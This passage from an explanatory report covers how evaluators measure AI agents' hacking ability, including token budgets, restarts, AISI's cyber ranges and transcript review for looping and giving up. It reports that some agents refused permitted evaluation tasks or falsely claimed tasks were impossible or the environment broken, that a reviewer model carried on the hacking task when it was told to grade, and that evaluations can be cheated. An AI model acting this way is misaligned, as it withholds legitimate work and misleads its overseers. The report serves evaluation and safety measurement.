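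Fan and colleagues tested four models on 200 CTF tasks, 33 simulated break-ins and 40 real vulnerabilities. They ran the vulnerability tests both with and without a description of the flaw. Their most useful baseline was the simple starting agent with 16 independent attempts. Going from 4 to 16 attempts raised its solve rate by only 1.4 percentage points on average. CyberEvolver beat its 16-attempt score by 13.6 points on average while using 17.5% fewer tokens. On one challenge that only 4.1% of 1,096 human teams had solved, the starting agent used its whole budget on an approach that failed, and a third-generation version succeeded in 18 steps.

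CyberEvolver also beat six agents that experts had designed by hand, but those had only 4 attempts at each task. ACE, which records lessons in a written playbook, was a fairer comparison. With the model Kimi-K2.5 and 16 attempts per target, CyberEvolver solved 72.7% of the simulated break-ins, the starting agent solved 60.6% with no memory of its failures, and ACE solved 54.5%. On the CTF tasks, ACE beat the starting agent by 43.2% to 39.6%. Keeping written lessons from failures can therefore work less well than starting afresh, although ACE solved only two fewer break-ins than the starting agent.

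The models' weights stayed the same, so the gain belongs to the system as a whole. On the simulated break-ins, Qwen3-235B trailed Kimi-K2.5 by 36 points with the starting agent but by only 9 with CyberEvolver. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes a larger effect from Incalmo, a scaffold in which the model chooses broad tasks, such as scanning a network, and specialised agents turn them into commands. Claude Sonnet 4 captured important data in 3 of 40 simulated networks with an earlier scaffold and in 37 with Incalmo. In such a system, much of the recovery from failed commands presumably happens outside the main model.

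With CyberEvolver, the agent's final transcript can therefore be misleading. The system had learned from several earlier failures and written the lessons into the scaffold before it produced the 18-step solution, but the transcript alone might suggest an agent that rarely needs to recover. To judge how the system responds to failure, an evaluator would also have to read the earlier attempts and the diagnoses. Fan and colleagues didn't study whether a scaffold rewritten for one target helps on another.

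### When tuning supplies the answer

Suppose an evaluator reads the failed transcripts from the notes website and adds a line to the prompt telling the agent to look up the right request format in the source code when a service rejects the one it used. This is sensible general advice, but the agent still fails. The evaluator then adds a line telling it to test whether export features skip permission checks. Now the agent succeeds, but the evaluator has given it the idea it was supposed to find on its own.

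Both lines look like ordinary prompt writing, and the transcript may seem to show excellent adaptation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that tuning on the tasks used for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

An evaluator can over-tune without putting any hints in the prompt. Suppose ten scaffolds are equally good, and each gives an agent a 50% chance of solving each of 40 tasks. The scores will still vary by luck, and the highest of the ten will average about 62%. An evaluator who reports only that score will overstate the agent's success rate by about 12 points on average. If the evaluator ran the chosen scaffold on new, similar tasks, the expected score would be 50%.

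The final tasks have to differ enough from the tuning tasks. If both sets contain a website with a faulty export feature, a hint about export features works on both. Wei and colleagues' development and test tasks came from the same competition, so their self-training result is stronger evidence of improvement on similar tasks than on unfamiliar ones. In *CTFusion*, agents scored about twice as high on a fixed public benchmark as in live competitions with unreleased tasks. Over-tuning, leaked solutions and harder live tasks could all have contributed to the gap.

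An attacker who has a copy of a particular program can practise on it until something works, so a test of that threat should allow tuning on that program. The resulting score doesn't measure how well the model would do on other targets.

Evaluators can estimate how much tuning inflated a scaffold's measured gain by reporting the gain on the tuning tasks next to the gain on tasks not used for tuning. If a new prompt adds 20 points on the tuning tasks and 5 on the others, the 5 points are the better estimate of how much the prompt would help an attacker on a new target.

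## Choosing the token budget and the number of attempts

After choosing a scaffold, an evaluator has to decide how many tokens the agent may use in each attempt and how many attempts it gets. This choice can reverse the ranking of two agents. The evaluator could use fifty million tokens serially, in one long attempt, or in parallel, in twenty separate attempts of 2.5 million each. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that a long attempt gives the agent room to explore and fix its mistakes, while separate attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

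### One long attempt or twenty short ones

Suppose that in 20% of its runs against the notes website, an agent finds a workable line of attack and recovers the flag within 2.5 million tokens. In the other 80% it settles on a request that can't work and repeats it forever. One run of 50 million tokens then succeeds 20% of the time, because the last 47.5 million tokens only buy more repetition. If the evaluator instead starts twenty independent runs of 2.5 million tokens, the probability that at least one succeeds is

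1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 98.8%.

If the target is much bigger, even a run on the right track might need 10 million tokens to map the system and build the attack. In that case, all twenty short runs stop too early and fail, while the single long run still succeeds 20% of the time. Five runs of 10 million tokens do better than both, with a 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, chance that at least one succeeds.

A different agent might abandon a failing approach after 2.5 million tokens and try a new one, with the same 20% chance of success each time. On the small website, this agent can try twenty approaches in a single long run.

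| Task and agent | One 50M run | Five 10M runs | Twenty 2.5M runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small website, agent that loops | 20% | 67% | 98.8% |
| Small website, agent that changes approach | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Large target, agent that loops | 20% | 67% | 0% |

An evaluator who used only short runs on the small website would conclude that the two agents were equally good. With one long run per agent, the evaluator would see a large difference, but it might not matter to an attacker who can restart freely.

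The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that the evaluator can reset the target, and that 20% is the agent's chance of solving this task. If 20% is instead an average over many tasks, the agent might solve a fifth of them every time and the rest never, so extra attempts would add nothing. Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases, which is one reason each extra attempt in Wei and colleagues' experiments added less than the one before.

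### What the timing of solves suggests

An evaluator can check for looping by counting how many of the runs that haven't yet succeeded do so in the next stretch of tokens. Out of 100 runs on the small website, the looping agent solves the task in 20 during the first 2.5 million tokens and in none of the other 80 afterwards. The agent that keeps picking new lines of attack succeeds in about 20% of the remaining runs in each stretch, first 20 of 100, then 16 of 80, then about 13 of 64. On the large target, where work accumulates, no run succeeds before 10 million tokens.

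Late solves are therefore a sign that runs were still making progress, and a long gap after some early solves may be a sign of looping. But an agent that lacks a crucial piece of knowledge may try one sensible idea after another and produce the same gap.

Pooling tasks of different difficulty can also make an agent look as if it is looping when it isn't. Suppose that in each stretch of tokens, an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task in one half of the set and no chance of solving any in the other half. Among the runs still going, 25% succeed in the first stretch, 17% in the second and 10% in the third. The rate falls because the solvable tasks drop out as they are solved, even though the agent's chance on each remaining solvable task stays the same.

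*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a related result about curves that plot an agent's success against the time humans need for a task. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, many of these curves are equally compatible with a risk of failure that falls, stays constant or rises as the agent gets further into a task. Some analysts had concluded from such curves that the risk falls.

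Repeated runs of the same task help to distinguish differences between tasks from chance. If an agent succeeds in 20% of runs because it always solves some tasks and never solves others, two runs of a randomly chosen task will both succeed 20% of the time. If every task is equally hard for it and the runs are independent, both will succeed only 4% of the time. Zhao warns that runs launched together may share infrastructure problems or make nearly identical choices, and recommends comparing runs from different batches. Although the proofs concern human time, not tokens, their practical lesson still applies, and evaluators should measure late solves task by task, with several runs of each.

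### Narrow tasks with 50 million tokens

Until about November 2025, large budgets seemed a waste of money. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, many models levelled off quickly because they had trouble keeping track of their situation, recovering from failures and planning far ahead. AISI and Irregular then tested older and newer models on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Older and newer models both succeeded more often with larger budgets, but the newer ones made better use of them.

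About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate across its tasks. If that pattern continued, matching the gain from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would require another twentyfold increase, to about a billion tokens per attempt.

The late solves show that some runs could still succeed after 10 million tokens. They don't show whether those agents had learned from their failures or just kept trying different things. AISI also cautioned that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely and couldn't separate the scaffold's contribution to the gain from the model's.

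A later analysis by AISI suggests that accumulated work matters on longer tasks. For each of 78 hacking tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens that any of 11 models had needed to solve it. This minimum rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would need. Across these and a set of software tasks, one-minute tasks took thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks took millions, and week-long tasks took billions. If late solves came only from agents stumbling on a quick solution after many bad ideas, a few lucky runs should have found it early, and the minimum would have been low even for long tasks. This isn't conclusive, since a small sample may contain no lucky runs.

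The same relationship means that a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. A model that fails a long task at 2.5 million tokens may have been making steady progress.

### How the budget changes the time horizon

AISI summarises a model's skill on narrow hacking tasks with an 80% time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For example, AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task.

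AISI reported in July 2026 that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon of frontier models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizon was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, enough to shorten a doubling time of 4 months to 2.5 months.

The 14-hour estimate is much less certain than the direction of the change. In May, the longest task in the suite took a human 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has added longer tasks, it had to extrapolate to reach 14 hours. Only a little over a third of the task times came from timing experts, and the rest were estimates. AISI had also written that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the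 cap, and the sixth on every attempt without it.

Newer models generally gain more from large budgets, but on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite, they do worse than their predecessors. An average score that rises with the budget can hide these declines. AISI reported the 10–30% figure before publishing the analysis behind it or a planned paper that breaks the scaling curves into their components. Some of the declines could be due to chance. If two models each have a 50% chance of solving a task and get five attempts each, the newer one will score lower about 38% of the time. Other declines might be real, for instance if a newer model is more likely to stick with a bad plan.

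### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's two earlier cyber ranges require much longer chains of work. The Last Ones is the 32-step attack on a corporate network, which CAISI describes as having about 20 machines on four subnetworks. Cooling Tower is the 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on both ranges. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no particular technical skill from the operator. This gain was still much smaller than the almost sixfold increase from eighteen months of model development. The best single run completed 22 steps. On the industrial range, the most recent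 models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

Models soon did much better. AISI reported in May 2026 that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. No model that AISI had tested by July finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The ranges resemble the large target in the worked example. Every new attempt starts at the beginning of the chain, so extra attempts help only if each is long enough to finish it.

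Average progress can also hide how a model fails. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI with a limit of 100 million tokens, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. Every Kimi K3 run might have stopped near step 17, which would suggest that the model lacked a particular skill. Or half the runs might have got stuck at step 2 and half finished, in which case restarting would be very effective. Evaluators should therefore publish the stopping point of every run.

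### Compaction and repeated answers

A large token budget allows fewer actions than one might expect, because an agent rereads its context before each action and the scaffold usually counts that context every time. With 100,000 tokens of context, an agent would use 2.5 million tokens in about 25 actions.

A long run would also overflow the context. Scaffolds avoid this by compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compacted the context once it passed 130,000 tokens. If the summary leaves out a failed action, the agent may repeat it, as agents with Cybench's short memory may have done.

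McFadyen and colleagues also allowed up to 999 answers per attempt. After each answer, the scaffold prompted the model to refine it or try something substantially different. In one version of the test, the model was told whether its answer was right, and in the other it was told only that the answer had been saved. A second model compared the answers and ended the attempt if three or more in a row meant the same thing.

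Repeated answers raised scores by 6 to 17 percentage points on all five benchmarks in the main experiment, which covered software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Feedback on whether an answer was right helped most on a test of expert knowledge, where extra answers added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Most CTF tasks and many real attacks provide similar feedback.

On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, the scaffold stopped 31% of attempts because the model kept repeating its answer after learning it was wrong. Only 0.3% of attempts ran out of tokens, so raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added just 0.3 points. The larger budget might have added more without the rule against repeated answers, since some agents may eventually have changed their approach. Such a rule saves money, but an evaluator who wants to study recovery from failure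 should turn it off in at least some runs. The rule also doesn't catch an agent that sends the same command two hundred times without submitting an answer.

For hacking, McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's data from 71 CTF tasks and The Last Ones. All ten models tested on the CTF tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving near 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Mythos Preview at a high score and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low one, apparently because Sonnet had reached the limit of its ability.

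They then found that, on the CTF tasks, newer models solved more tasks, solved the same tasks more reliably and used fewer tokens per solve. The first two gains were largest on harder tasks. Better recovery from failure would make a model more reliable, but so would better first ideas.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared serial and parallel spending directly by dividing a fixed number of tokens among one to ten runs. They did this only for the five benchmarks outside hacking. At the largest budgets, the average success rates on the three benchmarks where the agent works with tools were:

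| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Splitting the budget into ten runs helped only near the top of the range, from about 5–10 million tokens on TerminalBench and 23–30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. With smaller budgets, each run was too short to get far.

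The advantage of splitting tended to shrink in newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Newer agents may loop less and so need restarts less. However, a model that nearly always succeeds in one run also gains little from ten, whatever it does after a failure. The comparison included only six models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks.

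### Setting the budget and the number of attempts

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high at very small budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to runs that have stalled. AISI and Irregular both found this dip in their data on difficult tasks.

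In the worked example, the looping agent on the small website uses 12.5 million tokens per success with a limit of 2.5 million. With a limit of 50 million, its successful runs still stop at 2.5 million but the other 80% use all 50 million, so it uses about 200 million tokens per success. An attacker who can restart would choose the smaller limit. For an evaluator, the limit that uses the fewest tokens per success on the average task may be too small for the hardest tasks, so a sensible compromise is to run many attempts near that limit and a few with a much larger one.

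Individual runs are fairly cheap, but repeating them across a whole suite is expensive. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. At AISI's average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

Five attempts are often too few to show that a model can't do something. If a model fails all five, its true success rate could still be as high as 45% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). After ten failures, that upper end is 26%. A model with a 5% success rate will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, but an attacker who ran it a hundred times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

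Evaluators can save money by stopping early on tasks where the result is already clear and spending more on the others. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces software that does this by ending sampling when the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It requires more data if the estimated success rate is below 1%. In AISI's trials, the software cut the number of planned runs by 57–97% without affecting the scores. Those trials used public benchmarks such as mathematics problems and writing tasks, so evaluators should first check the software against complete results from hacking tests, where a single rare success may matter most.

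In a review of capability metrics, METR warned that evaluators can read results for smaller budgets off the transcripts of long attempts only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. An agent that knows it has 2.5 million tokens may go straight for the most promising attack, while one with 50 million may start with a thorough survey. METR thinks agents should ideally know their budget, though it is unclear how much difference this makes in practice. An evaluator who tells agents their budget should run separate attempts for the smaller budgets.

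### Does a rising curve show adaptation?

Most of these curves count a task as solved from the moment the agent first succeeds, so they can't fall. A curve that climbs within long single runs shows that some of the agents weren't permanently looping. But the agent that picks a new line of attack at random every 2.5 million tokens also produces a smoothly rising curve, even though it learns nothing from its failures.

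Long runs look less useful under other ways of testing. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment outside hacking in which researchers started five models afresh at each budget and made them keep working until they had used all of it. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, partly because the agents lost correct answers they had found earlier. On a CTF task, a submitted flag still counts if the agent later goes wrong, so the same problem would be harder to see.

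An evaluator can test whether an agent benefits from its own history by comparing one long run with independent restarts that use the same total number of tokens. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *When Agents Slow Down*, using 14 open-ended, numerically scored problems, such as packing shapes and speeding up code. They ran four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, for up to 100 million tokens, with five runs per problem.

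Their yardstick comes from a simple calculation. Suppose one batch contains n independent attempts and another contains m. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the batch of n wins with probability

n / (n + m).

On the Elo scale, which chess uses to turn win rates into ratings, this is a lead of 400 × log10(n/m) points. Ten times as many independent attempts are therefore worth 400 points on any problem. An agent that gains more than 400 points from ten times as many tokens is getting a benefit from its history that restarts wouldn't provide.

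Several agents beat this rate at small budgets, but with all the problems pooled, every agent had fallen below it by the largest budgets. On one packing problem, three runs of about 33 million tokens beat a single run of 100 million by 264 points, which corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten runs of 10 million by 355 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent may commit to an approach early and find it increasingly hard to abandon, although they haven't tested this explanation directly. The best human contestants on similar problems kept improving faster and faster for days, so the problems left room for learning.

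For a pass-or-fail hacking task, the equivalent yardstick is the chance that at least one of several fresh runs succeeds. If 20% of fresh runs succeed within 2.5 million tokens, four of them will include at least one success 59% of the time. An agent whose single runs of 10 million tokens succeed more often than that is benefiting from its history, while a lower rate means that restarting would have worked better. An agent that switches approaches at random would succeed about 59% of the time, even though its success rate rises with the token budget.

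The length of the restarts affects how well the longer run compares with them. If no fresh run can finish within 2.5 million tokens, any success in the longer run beats the restarts, perhaps only because the agent had time to read the source code. The comparison is fairest at the restart length that gives the best result for the same total budget. Even then, the longer run may benefit from useful discoveries in its history as well as from its failures. To isolate what the agent learned from failing, an evaluator would have to copy a run just after a failed action and continue it with and without the record of that failure, keeping the discoveries and the state of the target the same.

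## Reading transcripts for repetition, switching and giving up

Scores and budget curves can suggest that an agent was stuck, but evaluators have to read the transcripts to find out what it was doing. They usually start by reading a sample of failed attempts by hand and sorting the failures into categories. Then they use a program or a second language model to count each category across all the attempts. After checking the counts against human judgement, they fix any faults in the test and run it again.

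### AISI's study of 6,390 attempts

In October 2025, AISI published a study of this kind covering nine models from two developers. Each model attempted each of 71 private CTF tasks ten times, with the tools and token budget described earlier. AISI hid the models' names and numbered them by release date, A1 to A4 for one developer and B1 to B5 for the other. The newest from each developer, A4 and B5, solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as models from early 2024.

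The researchers first read failed attempts at ten tasks and found distinctive faults in several models:

| Model | Behaviour in failed attempts |
|---|---|
| A1 | Declared that it had exhausted every approach |
| A4 | Vacillated between approaches |
| B1 | Fell into repetitive tool calls and comments |
| B2, B3 | Became long-winded and incoherent, then stopped working on the task |
| B4, B5 | Refused some tasks or set off the developer's usage-policy warnings |

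A4 was among the best-scoring agents even though it wavered between approaches. It may have based some of those changes on what earlier errors had shown, though "vacillated" suggests undirected switching.

The researchers then used a program to count messages and tool calls. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, and those with fewer than 100 tended to be successes. About 30% of B4's transcripts had roughly 800. B4 called the tool for submitting flags about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. If nearly all of those calls came from the long transcripts, B4 averaged about 280 submissions in each.

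B4 was refusing to do the task, though those numbers alone make it look stuck in a loop. In the long transcripts, 95% of its messages were some version of an apology and a refusal, which it typically entered into the submission tool as if it were a flag. The scaffold marked each one wrong and prompted the model again. An evaluator who saw only the counts might have tried to stop the loop by banning repeated submissions, but B4 would presumably have refused in some other way.

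AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether B4 was able to solve tasks it had never attempted. How much the refusals affected B4's pass@10 score depends on how they were distributed across tasks. If B4 refused 30% of the time on every task, it still made about seven real attempts at each, and the score is only a little too low. If it always refused the same tasks, the score doesn't measure its ability to solve them.

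Giving up can look like looping too. The scaffold automatically prompted models to continue, so one that had given up could produce pages of farewells and requests for help. In a message that began "My dearest friend", A1 said it was resigning because it had no access to the program it was supposed to analyse. An evaluator reading such a message should check whether the program really was missing. For B1, B2 and B3, fewer than 75% of messages included a tool call, and the scaffold's repeated prompts filled context that the models could have used for the task.

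The categories also overlap. On ten tasks that no model solved, 20–60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 told the user that the task was impossible, asked for more information or gave the user instructions. So B1, the repetitive model, was also one of those that gave up. In their joint exercise, Seah and colleagues found that repetition often seemed to trigger giving up. One of their agents announced that it was giving up, failed to stop, and announced it again on the next turn.

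A3 and A4 hardly used reasoning, although AISI had set it to "high" for every model that offered it. This is another possible fault, and it could not have been found from their pass rates.

AISI couldn't say which of these faults it could have fixed with different prompts, a different scaffold or an effort to overcome the refusals. B4 might have scored much higher with such changes. B5's score of 55% may also be too low, since 31% of its transcripts contained a usage-policy warning. All nine models are now old, so the study is more useful as a guide to what can go wrong than as an estimate of how often current models loop or give up.

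### Choosing which attempts to read

Researchers at AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations later combined their experience into a guide. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, recommend reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others. They suggest several places to look for trouble:

- attempts that ended at a token limit or after a tool error
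- tasks that the model solved on some attempts but not on others
- easy tasks that the model failed although it had solved harder ones
- successes that took suspiciously few steps

A sample of attempts picked for being odd is good for finding faults but bad for estimating how common they are. A random sample avoids that problem but can miss rare faults. If a fault affects 5% of attempts, an evaluator who reads 20 at random has a 36% chance of missing it. Reading 60 lowers that chance to about 5%.

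Refusals and giving up usually appear at the start and end of a transcript, whereas loops and switching tend to be in the middle. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) tested agents on CTF tasks and found, through manual review, that they made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost. Some repeated failing commands, and others started over several times, often redoing work because they hadn't saved the results. A reviewer with little time could find the last step that made real progress and read on from there.

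The sample should also include successful attempts. Finding a repeated command in 60% of failed attempts would mean little if successful attempts contained one just as often. Failed attempts also tend to be much longer, so any given behaviour is more likely to appear in them. Comparing the same number of opening messages from each attempt would be fairer, though it would miss loops that start later.

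### From notes to categories

For each failure, a reviewer can write down what the agent tried, what the result was and what the agent did next. On the notes website, the entry might be "sent malformed request; got unreadable-format error; started guessing passwords". Writing this down before labelling the move "switching" lets a second reviewer check the entry and disagree with the label.

How an attempt ended is easy to record but often doesn't explain why it failed. *Reveree* (2026) sorted 852 failed attempts at reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) by how they ended. Half ran out of budget, 25% ended when the model gave up, 19% hit a cap on rounds of planning, and the rest ended in tool errors or were cut short. The models struggled mainly to understand the details of the program, which could lead to any of these endings.

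The most noticeable behaviour in a transcript may not be what caused the failure. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) describes an agent that spent about two-thirds of a run repeating earlier analysis as though it had never done it. The researchers attributed the final failure to the agent misreading a result and missing the way forward, rather than to the memory problem that the repetition suggests. They could study only an older system's failures, because every accepted run by the newer autonomous agents on the benchmark targets had succeeded.

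Evaluators should assign categories before they try any repairs, because a fix that happens to work may tempt them to call the failure superficial. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), two researchers independently categorised failures in 200 transcripts this way, then discussed their disagreements. They used "capability gap" for cases where the agent described the right attack but then issued malformed commands or used a tool incorrectly. On a set of mostly short web tasks, better tools resolved 68% of failures. Many of these "capability gaps" would therefore be spurious failures in METR's terms, so a category's name can mislead readers who haven't checked its definition.

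### ProjectDiscovery's audit of its own runs

The security company ProjectDiscovery found many failures of the same kind when it examined its own runs in 2026. Koyalwar's *Watching Agents Work* describes giving models 60 websites to attack, with a minimal prompt, no source code and no hints. Six of the websites turned out to be broken, leaving 54. The test included Anthropic models up to Claude Opus 4.8 and four downloadable models: Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and two versions of DeepSeek V4.

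Koyalwar read all 54 failed runs in the final data set (there were also 54 targets, by coincidence). In 46 of them, the agent attacked the right flaw but couldn't complete the exploit. In only one did the agent clearly fail to find the flaw, and the other seven fit neither group.

The agents that fit this pattern behaved very differently. One named the flaw and the right technique three times in forty turns, but did something else each time. Another worked out the whole attack but failed because it encoded one character incorrectly. A third read the correct address in a file, then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong one. A program that counted repeated actions might flag only the third. All three had the relevant security knowledge, and better use of feedback might have let the second and third succeed.

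The models may have been able to carry out these attacks but failed because of the prompt, the turn limit or bad luck, so Koyalwar did not conclude that they lacked the ability. Two measures that Koyalwar used to separate these explanations differed by a factor of about five, so the audit doesn't show how many of the failures an attacker could fix.

In most of the successful runs, the model guessed the exact flaw from how part of the website looked. Human testers, by contrast, learn to map a target, list its possible weaknesses and then try them. According to Koyalwar, the model's guesses were almost always right, and guessing was faster and cheaper than a systematic search.

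This suggests that reviewers might mistake a sudden jump to a new attack for undirected switching when the agent has recognised something. It is weaker evidence that guessing is the better strategy. Koyalwar didn't assign some agents to work methodically and others to guess, and recognition probably helps more on benchmark websites built around familiar flaws than it would on a well-defended company's network. Also, only one employee read and interpreted the transcripts, and a second reader might have divided the failures differently.

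Koyalwar could read the downloadable models' reasoning but only summaries for the others, and these left out much of what the audit needed. The reasoning helps distinguish switching from adaptation. If an agent abandons the export feature and tries the login page, its reasoning may show that the error prompted the change. A reviewer who sees only the actions may have to leave the case unclassified.

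### Counting with programs and model reviewers

Programs are a good way to start counting because they are cheap to run and give the same answer every time. Seah and colleagues, for example, counted three or more identical tool calls in a row as repetition. This rule would miss the retry loops in *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), where successive attempts differed superficially but kept failing in the same way. Similarly, when Dubois and colleagues searched transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", they found some refusals but missed others that were phrased differently.

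A second language model can handle more varied wording. AISI gave GPT-4.1 one message at a time and asked whether the message contained a particular statement, such as a claim that the task was impossible. This was more reliable than asking about a whole transcript. But it isn't suitable for finding loops, because one message doesn't show whether the agent has sent the same request before. To judge how the agent responds to failure, the reviewing model needs at least the failed action, its result and the next few actions.

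AISI paid about £30 to check 90 failed attempts for one statement. At that rate, checking all 6,390 attempts would cost about £2,100 per statement, or less because successful attempts are shorter.

AISI and the software group Meridian Labs have since released Inspect Scout, a free tool for running such checks on thousands of transcripts. Each check, called a scanner, can be a text search or a set of questions for a model. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* mentions ready-made scanners for refusals and for attempts to use unavailable tools. Dubois and colleagues used Inspect Scout to build a refusal scanner for CTF transcripts. At first the reviewing model sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, so they clarified the instructions. They also recommend asking the model to explain its answer before giving a label and to cite the messages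 it relied on, since models sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains how the US centre developed a similar system. CAISI was looking for cheating, but most of its method also works for detecting loops and giving up. It gave the reviewing models a rubric for each benchmark, listing the behaviours to score. It deliberately set the first reviewers to flag too much, because people could discard false alarms but would never see cases the models missed. CAISI staff checked the flagged messages, refined the rubric and kept their own labels to test later versions.

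CAISI also had several models review each transcript independently. When the models disagreed, the rubric was often unclear, so staff studied those cases and rewrote it. The final system still combines several reviewers' scores, so one model's occasional mistakes affect the result less. The reviewers did best when given concrete examples of what to flag and what to leave alone. A rubric for repetition might include the agent that adds a space to its rejected request and sends it again. As a counterexample, it might include an agent that resends a request after the website has restarted.

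CAISI's reviewers became much more reliable once they knew whether the agent had succeeded and what the intended solution was. This knowledge helps them spot unintended shortcuts. But a reviewer who knows that the flaw is in the export feature may judge every move away from it as a mistake, even if the error gave the agent good reason to look elsewhere. To label adaptation fairly, a reviewer should first see only what the agent had seen by that point.

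### Checking the reviewers

Evaluators can check a model reviewer by having people label a sample of the same transcripts. Dubois and colleagues recommend that this sample cover every category and every kind of outcome, as well as attempts where the reviewer found nothing. They labelled 400 attempts themselves, and their refusal scanner matched the human labels 99% of the time across four categories.

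Refusals are relatively easy to recognise, so one careful person could label them. Deciding whether an agent used the information in an error is more subjective, so an evaluator would need several people to label this without having seen the model's answers. They would probably agree less than 99% of the time.

The check also showed that the categories missed some cases, in which models abandoned a task and claimed that it was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken. Dubois and colleagues expanded their definition of "indirect refusal" to include these cases. The broader definition makes sense for finding attempts that may understate a model's ability, but it combines unwillingness with giving up. An evaluator interested in recovery from failure should separate the two, perhaps by recording whether the agent made a serious effort before it stopped.

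High accuracy can be misleading when a behaviour is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 failed attempts contain undirected switching. A reviewer that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the others will report 45 real cases and 95 false ones, for a total of 140. It is right about 90% of the attempts, yet its count is almost three times too high. (A reviewer that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time.)

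If human labels reveal both error rates, the evaluator can correct the count:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

Here that gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%, which is the true share. The correction works only if the error rates are accurate, and they may differ between models. If two models both switched in 5% of attempts, but the reviewer wrongly flagged 10% of the first model's attempts without a switch and 5% of the second's, it would report 14% switching for the first model and about 9% for the second.

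AISI's study contains a likely example of such a difference. Its scan found that the two newest models almost never declared a task impossible or asked the user for help. But more than 75% of B5's commentary messages were empty, and the scan didn't cover the models' private reasoning. B5 may have been more persistent than the older models, or it may have written less for the scan to find. AISI checked its scanners only by looking at a few positive and negative results, and recommended a proper statistical check in future.

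### Following very long runs

In October 2026, AISI released Transect, a tool built on Inspect Scout for transcripts that are too long to read in full. It puts a run on a timeline and marks events that the transcript records directly, such as token use, operator messages and the points where the scaffold condensed the context. One or more models then label what the agent was doing at each stage. A reviewer can click any label to read the original messages.

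A hacking evaluator could use this to see, for instance, whether an agent retried a failed request just after the scaffold condensed its context. The timing alone wouldn't prove that the missing history caused the retry, but the reviewer would know where to look.

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the tool on a single run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a machine-learning paper. The team hasn't yet published a hacking example. The main agent produced 580 outputs and launched subagents 79 times. Subagents generated 89% of the tokens, so anyone who read only the main agent's messages would have missed most of the work. By default, Transect labels subagents by the instructions they received, which may not match what they did.

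The reviewing model labelled each of the 580 outputs five times, choosing the agent's main activity from a list. All five labels agreed for about 82% of outputs. This agreement measures only consistency, since a model can make the same mistake five times. Pilditch and colleagues therefore say that only a comparison with something like independent expert labels can show whether the labels are correct.

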